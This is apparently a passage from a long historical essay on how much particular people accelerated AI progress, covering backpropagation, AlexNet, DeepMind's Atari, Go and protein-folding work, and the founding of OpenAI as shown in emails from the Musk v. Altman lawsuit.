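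Somebody could perhaps have started it much earlier. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the early 1960s trying to train a network with two layers. Widrow said they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, but they had modelled neurons as switches that are either on or off, and backpropagation needs outputs that change smoothly. Minsky refused to sponsor Werbos because biologists held that a neuron either fires or doesn't. This resembles the hourglass, which people could have invented years before they did. But Minsky also thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. If so, an earlier discovery would mostly have had to wait for better technology, as the idea of the transistor did.

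### The unfashionable years

LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Labs in 1988. There he applied backpropagation to convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image and therefore need far fewer weights. At one point his system read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States. It did much worse on larger, more complicated images, and by the 2000s most researchers preferred support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method of sorting data into classes.

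In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber, worked out why deep networks were hard to train. Each layer multiplies the error signal by *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is a unit's output, and that factor is never more than 0.25. With weights of around 1, ten layers shrink the signal about a millionfold, so the early layers hardly learn.

The researchers who kept working on neural networks included Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research groups. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation under his leadership, which regularly brought him, LeCun and Bengio together. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) argues that without the move to Canada, Hinton would have had to change his topic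 to get funding, and the lean years would have lasted longer. The claim about Hinton's funding is plausible, though it draws on an interview with him. The claim about the lean years is a bigger one, because LeCun and Schmidhuber had their own jobs and funding.

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published the deep belief network, which worked around the shrinking error signal. They trained one layer at a time without labels, so that each layer learned to encode the output of the layer below. Backpropagation then only adjusted weights that were already sensible. The network misread 1.2 percent of the images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The phrase "deep learning" caught on around this time, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

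Training layers separately turned out to be unnecessary. A convolutional network had already reached an error rate of 0.4 percent without it in 2003, though with the help of artificially distorted extra examples. Schmidhuber had also used a similar technique to train stacked networks in 1991. The 2006 papers mattered more for drawing people into the subject when it was barely respectable. Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that as recently as 2007, "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference".

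### From graphics chips to AlexNet

Researchers had tried neural networks on graphics chips before Nvidia made it easy with its CUDA software at the end of 2006. One group reported a twentyfold speed-up in 2004, and another made convolutional networks up to four times faster earlier in 2006.

In June 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford showed that a GPU could train deep belief networks many times faster than an ordinary processor. That same month Fei-Fei Li's team presented ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, at a conference in Miami, where the organisers gave it only a poster slot. Hinton's group used Nvidia's CUDA software for speech recognition that year, and Hinton was surprised by how well it worked. He told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and then asked the company for a free one, but by his account in Understanding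 AI, it refused.

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group cut the MNIST error to 0.35 percent. They used ordinary backpropagation with many distorted digits as training data, and a GPU that made training up to 50 times faster. The survey concludes that hardware seemed to matter more than new algorithms, because backpropagation was decades old by then. Also in 2010, Li held the first ImageNet contest. The best of 11 teams got 28.2 percent of the images wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The 2011 winner did only slightly better, and fewer teams entered.

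Speech recognition adopted deep networks faster. Microsoft had a breakthrough system based on them in 2011, and Google's speech team adopted the same approach soon afterwards. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists Microsoft's system alongside the 2012 image result as a highlight of the period. Neither company's work was independent of Hinton's group, because his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed had worked with Microsoft's team, and another student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google.

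Cireşan's group is a better test. In the first round of a 2011 contest to recognise traffic signs, it had an error rate of 1.02 percent, against 1.03 percent for Pierre Sermanet and LeCun. In the final that summer, its error rate was 0.56 percent, half the human rate. Sermanet and LeCun made three times as many errors as Cireşan's group, and the best system without a neural network made six times as many.

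In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported near-human performance on handwritten digits and record results on many common image tests. In June, a team at Google described a network with a billion connections, trained on 16,000 processor cores, that had learned to recognize cats from unlabeled YouTube videos. The researchers then applied it to ImageNet and got the best result so far on a version with about 20,000 categories.

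The organisers announced the third ImageNet contest on 7 May and released the training images on 16 June (ImageNet, 2012). Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered as SuperVision. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 650,000 neurons, 60 million weights and eight layers. Training it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards.

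Programs in this contest could make five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error if none of them was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, or 16.4 percent without extra training images. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent. According to the team descriptions published by ImageNet, the other entrants in this task relied on hand-designed image features. Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October. Hinton recalled that by 2013 "pretty much all the computer vision research had switched to neural nets".

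AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement equaled three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal had changed linearly. Two years of earlier results are too few to determine which had. The trend also came from methods that neural networks were about to replace. To estimate how long the same advance would have taken without AlexNet, we need to know when another group would have entered a large convolutional network.

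Such a group could have won without matching AlexNet. Spreading the network over two GPUs, which let the team double the number of feature detectors in most layers, cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and a step that evened out the brightness of the signals cut it by another 1.2. AlexNet's lead was about ten points, so a rival without either would still have won easily. Two other ingredients were harder to do without. The team replaced the squeezing function with a simpler one that leaves positive numbers alone, which made training six times faster in one test. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, say they could not have experimented with such large networks using traditional neurons. The team also used dropout, a recent invention of Hinton's group that randomly switches off neurons during training to stop the network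 from memorising its examples. The Swiss group would also have had to move from traffic signs of 48 by 48 pixels to photographs of 256 by 256, which have 28 times as many pixels. This would have taken a good deal of engineering but no new principle.

### Did the boom need three unlikely bets?

Understanding AI attributes the deep learning boom to three people who persisted despite widespread criticism: Hinton with his neural networks, Li with ImageNet, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia with CUDA. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* also says that each of the three elements needed the others, and AlexNet used all three. If each was necessary and no one else would have supplied it, the boom depended on three improbable decisions and could easily have come much later.

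The networks were the part of the revival that other researchers could most readily have supplied. LeCun had built convolutional networks in the late 1980s, and AlexNet was largely a much bigger version of his design, with a thousand times as many weights as his 1998 network. The Swiss group had its own fast GPU program, and Google had a large network and ImageNet results by June 2012.

ImageNet had weaker competitors. LabelMe offered hundreds of thousands of images, and PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest, had run since 2005. The ESP dataset came from a game in which players labelled pictures, but its owners kept most of it private, according to Pinecone. Li had very little encouragement, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". But she was lucky in her timing. Her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a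 website for hiring people to do small online tasks, had opened only a couple of years before, and using it cut the job to two years. Nobody could easily have built ImageNet much earlier, but without Li it might have taken several more years before someone else wanted to build it.

However, if ImageNet had come later, the boom would have been delayed by less time than the dataset was. ImageNet had been public for three years before AlexNet, so some of the delay would have shortened that gap instead of postponing AlexNet. Neural networks were also outperforming other methods on speech, handwriting and traffic signs without it. The main loss would have been the ImageNet contest, where two years of disappointing results from conventional methods made AlexNet's win in the third year hard to ignore.

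CUDA also had alternatives. People had trained networks on GPUs without it, and OpenCL, a standard for programming several makers' chips, appeared at the end of 2008. Google ran its cat network on 1,000 ordinary machines without GPUs. A rich company could therefore manage without CUDA, but two students and their supervisor probably couldn't. Without Huang's decision, the breakthrough might have come at about the same time but from a corporation, which would then have owned the early lead.

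So each element was necessary, but the people behind them were less so. One reader of the Understanding AI article went further and argued that the sceptics had been right, because none of the elements worked well until someone combined them.

### The case that cheaper chips made it due

The rival explanation is that neural networks succeeded in 2012 because computers had become fast enough. Schmidhuber wrote in his survey that GPU-based computers had a million times the power of desktop machines of the early 1990s, which let error signals reach a few layers further down in a reasonable time, even in traditional networks. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In 2022, Hinton said of the previous ten years of progress that it was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware".

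This is a good explanation of why nobody built AlexNet in 1995, but a weaker one of why it appeared in exactly 2012, because such networks gradually became faster and cheaper to train. If chips double in speed every two years, training that took five and a half days in 2012 would have taken about three weeks on chips from four years earlier, which is slow but bearable, and a day and a half on chips from four years later. Each year, cheaper hardware lets more people try and reduces the time and money lost in a failed attempt, though it doesn't produce a result by itself.

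Few people in computer vision were trying neural networks, though. Around this time, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In the 2012 contest, the chips were available to every team, but only one used them for a deep network. The hardware argument therefore works only if some people believe in the method, or if computing eventually becomes so cheap that sceptics try it too.

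### Credit and Hinton's own account

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber objected in a blog post that the citation credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation". Schmidhuber's history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), gives priority to Linnainmaa and dates the first efficient version for neural networks to Werbos in 1981.

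Schmidhuber is an interested party, since his group competes for the same credit, but his dates are largely right. The stronger his case that others preceded Hinton, the more replaceable Hinton was, and the less good or harm can be attributed to him. The same applies to Schmidhuber's own group, whose GPU networks he describes in his survey as a commercially relevant advance in efficient coding but not a scientific breakthrough. Linnainmaa, like Mendel, published first but had little influence on what followed. Hinton invented neither backpropagation nor convolutional networks, but he may still have had more influence than anyone who did.

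Much of Hinton's influence came through other people. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* counts more than 30 doctoral students he mentored, including Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. LeCun, the most obvious replacement for Hinton in 2012, had worked in his lab. Raina and his colleagues at Stanford were speeding up Hinton's deep belief networks.

Hinton's remark that somebody else would have done the work is therefore believable for 2012 but more doubtful for the decades before. His motives also support this view. He was largely trying to understand the brain, and the 1986 paper ends by suggesting a search for more biologically plausible ways to learn. He considered the Boltzmann machine the nicest piece of theory he would ever do, and was disappointed that backpropagation beat it. Few people would work on neural networks whether or not they were useful, but someone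 with these interests would. By 2012 the networks were winning contests, which gave people with more ordinary motives a reason to work on them.

LeCun told VentureBeat that he had "very little doubt" the field would eventually adopt techniques like theirs. But people who turn out to be right tend to remember being more certain than they were, and "eventually" could mean as early as 2013 or as late as 2025.

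### How much later without them

If Hinton's group had stopped work in 2009, with its earlier papers in print and its former students still in the field, at least three other groups could have produced something like AlexNet: Cireşan's, LeCun's and Google's. If each had a rate of between 0.15 and 0.5 successes a year, the arrival-rate formula gives an expected delay of eight months to just over two years. These rates are guesses, but the traffic-sign contest and Google's ImageNet result make much lower ones hard to defend. The ImageNet contest took place only once a year, so the most likely dates for an equally public victory are the autumns of 2013 and 2014. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* includes convolutional networks from New York University, where LeCun worked, but they came after AlexNet and so can't show what the university's researchers would have done without it.

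If Hinton had never entered the field, the delay would probably have been longer, perhaps one to five years. LeCun would have found backpropagation anyway, and the Swiss group's wins depended little on the 2006 papers. But no Toronto students would have taken deep networks to Microsoft and Google, and there would probably have been no CIFAR programme on neural computation to keep the other researchers working together.

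Without Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber and everyone they trained, nobody would have had a working large network in 2012. Someone else would have had to take up a method that textbooks described as a dead end, make it work and convince a hostile field, which could hardly have taken less than about three years. A delay of much more than ten years also seems unlikely. Speech engineers had never given up on shallow networks and still routinely combined them with statistical models in the early 2000s, so they had a reason to add layers once they had enough computing power. If chips had kept improving at the same rate, those of 2020 would have trained AlexNet in about eight hours, and a curious student with two gaming cards could have tried it overnight.

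## DeepMind and the first labs aiming at general intelligence, 2010 to 2016

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in November 2010, almost two years before AlexNet, and said from the beginning that they wanted to build AGI. That goal required strong researchers, a lot of money and a method that worked, and DeepMind had all three by 2014. How much difference its founders made depends on how soon someone else would have brought all three together.

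### How the founders met

Around 2000, while working as a software engineer, Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that human-level AI was coming. He put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 50 percent, and told TIME in 2023 that he had never changed this forecast. In 2003 he began a doctorate at the Swiss institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber's group worked. His thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London.

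Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had run a games company, Elixir Studios, before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. By the time he finished it, he had decided to pursue AGI. His university friend David Silver was a possible partner, but the blogger millicosm writes in *Book Review* that Silver was "still feeling burned" by his time at Elixir, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Suleyman, a political activist, was a childhood friend of Hassabis.

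If Legg had taken a job in another city, DeepMind might never have existed. But Kurzweil's book was a bestseller, and other readers could have met and started a similar company.

They would have had to withstand ridicule. The host of Google DeepMind's podcast recalls Legg describing AGI as belonging to "the lunatic fringe" in those days. Legg used to raise the subject in job interviews to see how applicants reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Hinton and Bengio both thought his forecast was crazy, and neither changed his mind until 2023. The term itself was obscure. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002, then popularised it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

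### Who else could have filled the same place

Several other groups were interested in general intelligence or had the means to work on it. One of their methods, reinforcement learning, trains a program by trial and error, using rewards instead of correct answers.

| Group | Aim | Main method around 2012 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's projects, such as OpenCog | AGI | A mix of logic and learning programs | Very little |
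| Numenta (2005) | Machines that work like the brain's cortex | Its own model of the cortex | Private backing |
| Vicarious (2010) | Human-level AI | Its own brain-inspired models of vision | Rich technology investors |
| Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta | Understanding intelligence | Reinforcement learning, mostly without deep networks | Research grants |
| Google Brain (2011) | Better neural networks, partly for Google's products | Deep networks | Google's |
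| Facebook's AI lab (2013) | Long-term AI research | Deep networks | Facebook's |

Goertzel was aiming at general intelligence before DeepMind's founders were, but he never had enough money, and his method was not about to advance rapidly. Numenta's founder, Jeff Hawkins, was wealthy and had made his name with handheld computers, but the company was mainly trying to explain the cortex.

Vicarious is the closest match to DeepMind. Dileep George left Numenta in 2010 to start it with D. Scott Phoenix, the same year DeepMind was founded and with the same aim of building general intelligence. Measured by aim alone, DeepMind's runner-up gap is therefore about zero. However, Vicarious relied on its own models of vision and didn't switch to ordinary deep networks when these began to win contests. DeepMind's founders weren't deep learning specialists either, but they hired many of the people who knew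 how to train these networks. Vicarious might have switched if DeepMind hadn't already hired so many of them.

Sutton's group had some of the best people in reinforcement learning. Silver had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go there. Without deep networks or a company's budget, the group would probably have produced the ideas and left others to build the large systems.

By 2012 Google Brain was the group best placed to do DeepMind's research, because it had money, talent and deep networks. It lacked a leader who wanted to build AGI and would spend years on games to get there. Facebook was in much the same position from the end of 2013, when it hired LeCun to run its new lab. So nobody could have taken DeepMind's place in 2010, but by the end of 2013 Google and Facebook could have if their leaders had wanted to.

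### Learning Atari games from the screen

DeepMind's first famous result came in December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play video games from the screen's pixels and the score, without knowing the rules.

The program estimates a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Rewards further in the future count for less, so each step of delay multiplies them by a factor *γ* slightly below 1. If the estimates are right, then on average:

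*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The method, called Q-learning, starts with bad estimates and repeatedly moves the left side of the equation closer to the right side. Suppose the program estimates the value of moving the paddle left at 5. It moves left, scores 1 point, and estimates the value of the best action on the next screen at 6. With *γ* at 0.9, the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.4, so the estimate of 5 was too low, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise it.

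A convolutional network calculated *Q*. It took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one value of *Q* for each of the 4 to 18 possible joystick actions. At first the program moved entirely at random, and over the first million frames it shifted towards choosing the action with the highest *Q* nine times out of ten.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often failed because the estimates could become unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, and the program's current behaviour determines what it sees next. If it starts moving left more often, it soon learns only from the left side of the screen. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples of them, mixing old behaviour with new.

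Mnih and colleagues tested the program on seven games with the same settings. It beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. A 2015 version played 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this version calculated the right side of the equation with a second copy of the network, which it updated only periodically so that the target didn't change at every step. The program's generality was limited, because a network that had learned one game could not play another well. A few games stayed difficult for years, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 games to 2020.

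Few of the components of DeepMind's Atari program were new. Twenty years earlier, the backgammon program TD-Gammon had learned to play at a superhuman level with a small neural network. Most researchers decided backgammon was a special case after the same approach did badly at chess and Go. Somebody had already combined experience replay with Q-learning and a simple network. Researchers at the University of Alberta had assembled the collection of Atari games, and DeepMind ran its convolutions on the GPU code that Krizhevsky had written for AlexNet.

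No independent group published the same result, so the gap between DeepMind and a runner-up can't be measured cleanly. One reason is that DeepMind had hired the researchers who might have been runners-up. The paper's seven authors include former doctoral students of Hinton, LeCun, Schmidhuber and Sutton. Another of the seven, Martin Riedmiller, invented neural fitted Q-learning, which Mnih and colleagues describe as perhaps the most similar earlier work. Without DeepMind, these people would have been spread over five or six laboratories, each with part of the solution. In 2013, Schmidhuber's group published a network that had learned to drive in a racing game from raw images, though it used a method modelled on evolution.

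AlexNet had shown only 14 months earlier what large convolutional networks could do, and the Atari collection was about as recent. If four groups each had a 15 to 30 percent chance of success per year, the expected delay without DeepMind would have been about one to two years. These rates are guesses, but enough people had relevant experience that a delay of five years is unlikely.

### The sale to Google

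Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after the Atari paper, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook offered more, according to *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby. The think tank CFR says Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough compute, and because he was tired of raising money.

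Three serious buyers would suggest that DeepMind was replaceable, because large firms that already wanted such a lab would presumably have paid to build one if DeepMind had not existed. Google had bought Hinton's company the year before and Facebook had just hired LeCun, so both were already recruiting neural network researchers.

But the bids were not independent. Musk had boasted to Larry Page about his investment, which may have prompted Google's interest. The bidders were also trying to buy an existing team in 2014, which is weak evidence that they would have started one in 2010. Zuckerberg's answer suggests that Facebook would have built a good neural network lab with no particular interest in AGI, which is roughly what it did.

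Peter Thiel's change of mind about DeepMind indicates how quickly general AI became fashionable. Hagey recounts in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that DeepMind met Thiel, an early investor, through the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel had liked the company partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. His idea of what counted as mainstream was unusual, but if he was even partly right, DeepMind was far ahead of other investors' tastes for only two or three years.

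The founders did not stay entirely happy with the sale, and later tried and failed to win independent oversight of their work. According to Mallaby, cited in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis was not always attached to the deal.

### AlphaGo and Facebook's Go program

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. It has around 10^170 possible positions, compared with about 10^47 for chess, so a program can't win by searching most of the likely continuations. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that before 2016, the expert consensus was that a program that could beat a top professional was at least a decade away.

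DeepMind's program AlphaGo, whose development Silver led, used two kinds of neural network to narrow the search. A policy network estimated how likely each move was to be a good one. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. A value network looked at a position and estimated who would win. AlphaGo then explored possible continuations one at a time, at each step choosing the move with the highest score:

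score = average result so far + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* sets how much the program explores. A move with a high *P* gets a large bonus at first. After nine tries the bonus has fallen to a tenth of its initial size, and the search returns to the move only if the results have been good. AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

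AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began work on Facebook's rival Go program, darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Their network learned to predict the next three moves instead of one, and trained for about two weeks on four GPUs. Tian and Zhu (2015) report in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* that their best network alone won 73 percent of games against Pachi, an established Go program, when Pachi could search deeply. The strongest earlier network had won 11 percent. With search added, darkforest reached the level of a strong amateur, 5 dan on an online Go server, and took third place in a January 2016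 tournament.

This made Darkforest about as good as the leading commercial programs, Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against those two and three weaker programs. So Facebook's method was close to DeepMind's, but its program was much weaker. Darkforest had no value network, and two people had been working on it for eight months, whereas DeepMind had a large team.

The most important step does seem to have been a multiple discovery. Around the end of 2014, two groups independently showed that a deep convolutional network could predict expert Go moves well. One group included Silver, and the other was two researchers at the University of Edinburgh. Sutskever had worked on predicting Go moves with neural networks as early as 2008. The experts' ten-year forecast assumed slow improvement in the old search methods. Much of AlphaGo's apparent lead over that forecast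 therefore came from deep networks in general, which other people were already applying to Go.

By March 2017 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating professional Go players. Tencent was therefore about a year behind DeepMind, but it had DeepMind's published method to work from. Without that method, other groups would have had to think of the value network themselves and discover that such a large effort was worthwhile. A delay of one to three years is more plausible than ten, because Facebook had already started working on Go and could have afforded a much larger project.

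### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's later work on proteins is a better test, because independent judges measured it against about a hundred other groups on the same problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, groups try to predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and around 90 is as close as two experiments on the same protein usually come to each other.

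DeepMind's first CASP entry, AlphaFold, won in 2018 with a median score of 68.5. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4. It was competitive with experiment on about two thirds of the targets, and other groups did better on only four, according to the organisers' report (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). In the official ranking, which adds up how far each group was above the average, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 points and David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which came second, had 92.1 (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*). On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60 (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*).

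Baker's group then came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy surprisingly fast. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), published in July, introduced RoseTTAFold. The system had entered blind tests on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the CASP14 announcement quoted in Helliwell's *DeepMind and CASP14*. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but it could predict the structures of many proteins in about ten minutes on a single gaming GPU.

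Those five and a half months are weak evidence of what would have happened without DeepMind. Baek and colleagues built their networks by trying combinations of five features of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had presented at the conference, such as training the whole system at once from the amino acid sequence to the final shape. They also knew the problem could be solved. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on competing methods, argued in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that this knowledge had turned most of the remaining problems from science into engineering.

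AlQuraishi's own forecasts give a much longer estimate. In 2018 he expected scores above 90 only in the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold 2 seven to nine years early. He was a well-informed rival, but experts had been far too pessimistic about Go, and he may have made the same mistake.

The scores allow a third estimate. On the hardest class of targets, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind raised it to 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, when its rivals were just under 60. The rivals had gained about 5 points a year since 2016, and at that rate they would have needed more than five years to gain another 27. At the rate the best score rose from 2016 to 2018, about 9.5 points a year, they would have needed about three. Some of the rivals' progress came from copying the first AlphaFold, whose methods DeepMind had explained in detail, so without DeepMind they would have started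 from a lower score. But many more people were applying deep learning to proteins each year. Three to six years seems a fair estimate of the speed-up, which is the largest of the three cases.

DeepMind's lead was much longer in protein structure prediction than in games, partly because of how it staffed the work. It put experienced full-time researchers on one problem, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the summary they submitted to the contest. University laboratories lose their students every few years, and each student needs a separate achievement. Many of the ideas were already in circulation. AlQuraishi and another group had each built systems in 2018 that were trained end to end, from a protein's sequence to its shape, and his laboratory had spent two years on a kind of network similar to one he believed AlphaFold 2 used. AlQuraishi also warned against treating the team members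 as "substitutable", and thought that different people within DeepMind would probably have got a different result.

Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The program brought a result in biology forward by years, but it is specialised and did much less to bring AGI forward.

### Did DeepMind make AGI respectable?

The case for the founders' importance is that they turned a fringe idea into paid research, with a London office and papers in *Nature*. A student interested in AGI in 2009 had little choice but to join Goertzel or keep quiet about it, but by 2014 could work for Google alongside some of the best researchers in the field. Mallaby goes further and writes that "a remarkably small number of people" are willing a new kind of intelligence into the world, though the long time he spent with one of them as a biographer may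 have inclined him to that view.

DeepMind made AGI respectable slowly, if at all. Hinton and Bengio knew its work well, but AlphaGo did not persuade them that Legg's forecast was reasonable. They changed their minds only in 2023, when language models had become far more capable. Even inside the company, an AGI discussion group that Legg started had about 600 members in 2023, roughly a quarter of the staff. Many of the other employees had presumably joined for the colleagues, the pay or the computers.

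The opposing view is that success with neural networks would have drawn people to AGI anyway. Human-level AI is much easier to believe in after watching a program learn to recognise objects, and DeepMind had no part in AlexNet. Vicarious was founded in the same year as DeepMind with the same goal, and Kurzweil's books had already won over plenty of wealthy readers. But Google Brain and Facebook had excellent results and large budgets for years without organising themselves around AGI. People who wanted better speech recognition or photo tagging could have kept improving both for a long time without pursuing AGI.

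The next lab to combine the aim of general intelligence with deep learning and large sums of money was OpenAI, founded in December 2015, five years after DeepMind. Its founders were partly reacting to DeepMind, so without it they might have started later. They might also have started sooner, because more of the best researchers would have been available. Once AlexNet had shown what deep learning could do, two or three years would have been enough for somebody to raise the money, so without DeepMind the first well-funded AGI lab would most likely have opened between 2014 and 2018.

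## The founding of OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Many of their emails from the following years became public when Musk sued the company, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The emails are better evidence than the founders' later recollections, because the writers didn't yet know how things would turn out. But the two sides of the lawsuit influenced which emails became public.

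### Why the founders wanted a rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the 50 best researchers and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

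Altman assumed in his email that AI would arrive regardless and that only its first owner was undecided, so a new lab would change the form AI took but not when it arrived. He didn't consider that, even if AI was inevitable, another lab could bring it sooner, either through its own work or by making the first lab hurry. Anyone who distrusts the leading lab could also use his argument, including Musk when he started xAI to compete with OpenAI in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk in 2026, said that while AI safety remains unsolved, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race", according to Local News Matters.

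Musk was intensely afraid of Google. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years would probably pass 10 percent, and wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind had also chosen Google over him in 2014, and Mallaby writes in his biography of Hassabis that Musk was still bitter about it a year later. OpenAI's lawyer argued at the trial that Musk's ultimate concern was beating Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

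The other two principal founders were Greg Brockman, a software engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper. In 2017 they wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one. According to Mallaby, Sutskever loved that OpenAI revered engineers, while DeepMind's leaders disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force.

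Researchers did not at first join OpenAI for the money. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google. The first offers to researchers were for $175,000 a year and some Y Combinator stock, and the founders added $100,000 to them the day after the launch. One recruit, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. An ordinary commercial lab could hardly have hired these people for this pay, so the nonprofit mission was part of what made OpenAI possible. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that sharing all research was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that OpenAI could stop later.

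### Musk's testimony and the replies to it

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He told the court that he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people, taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026).

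Musk's claim to the idea is doubtful. The first email in the collection is Altman's proposal, and Musk's reply doesn't read as if he had already suggested it. However, Fortune (2026) reports that the two men had spent weeks discussing their fears about Google, so the idea may have come out of those conversations. Musk did change the plan. Altman wanted the lab to be part of Y Combinator, but Musk insisted in a November 2015 email that it should be independent. In the same email, he questioned the nonprofit structure that he later sued to defend, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

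Musk's claim to have named OpenAI is more plausible. Three weeks before the launch, Altman was still calling the project "YC AI", and Brockman asked Musk for help with a new name.

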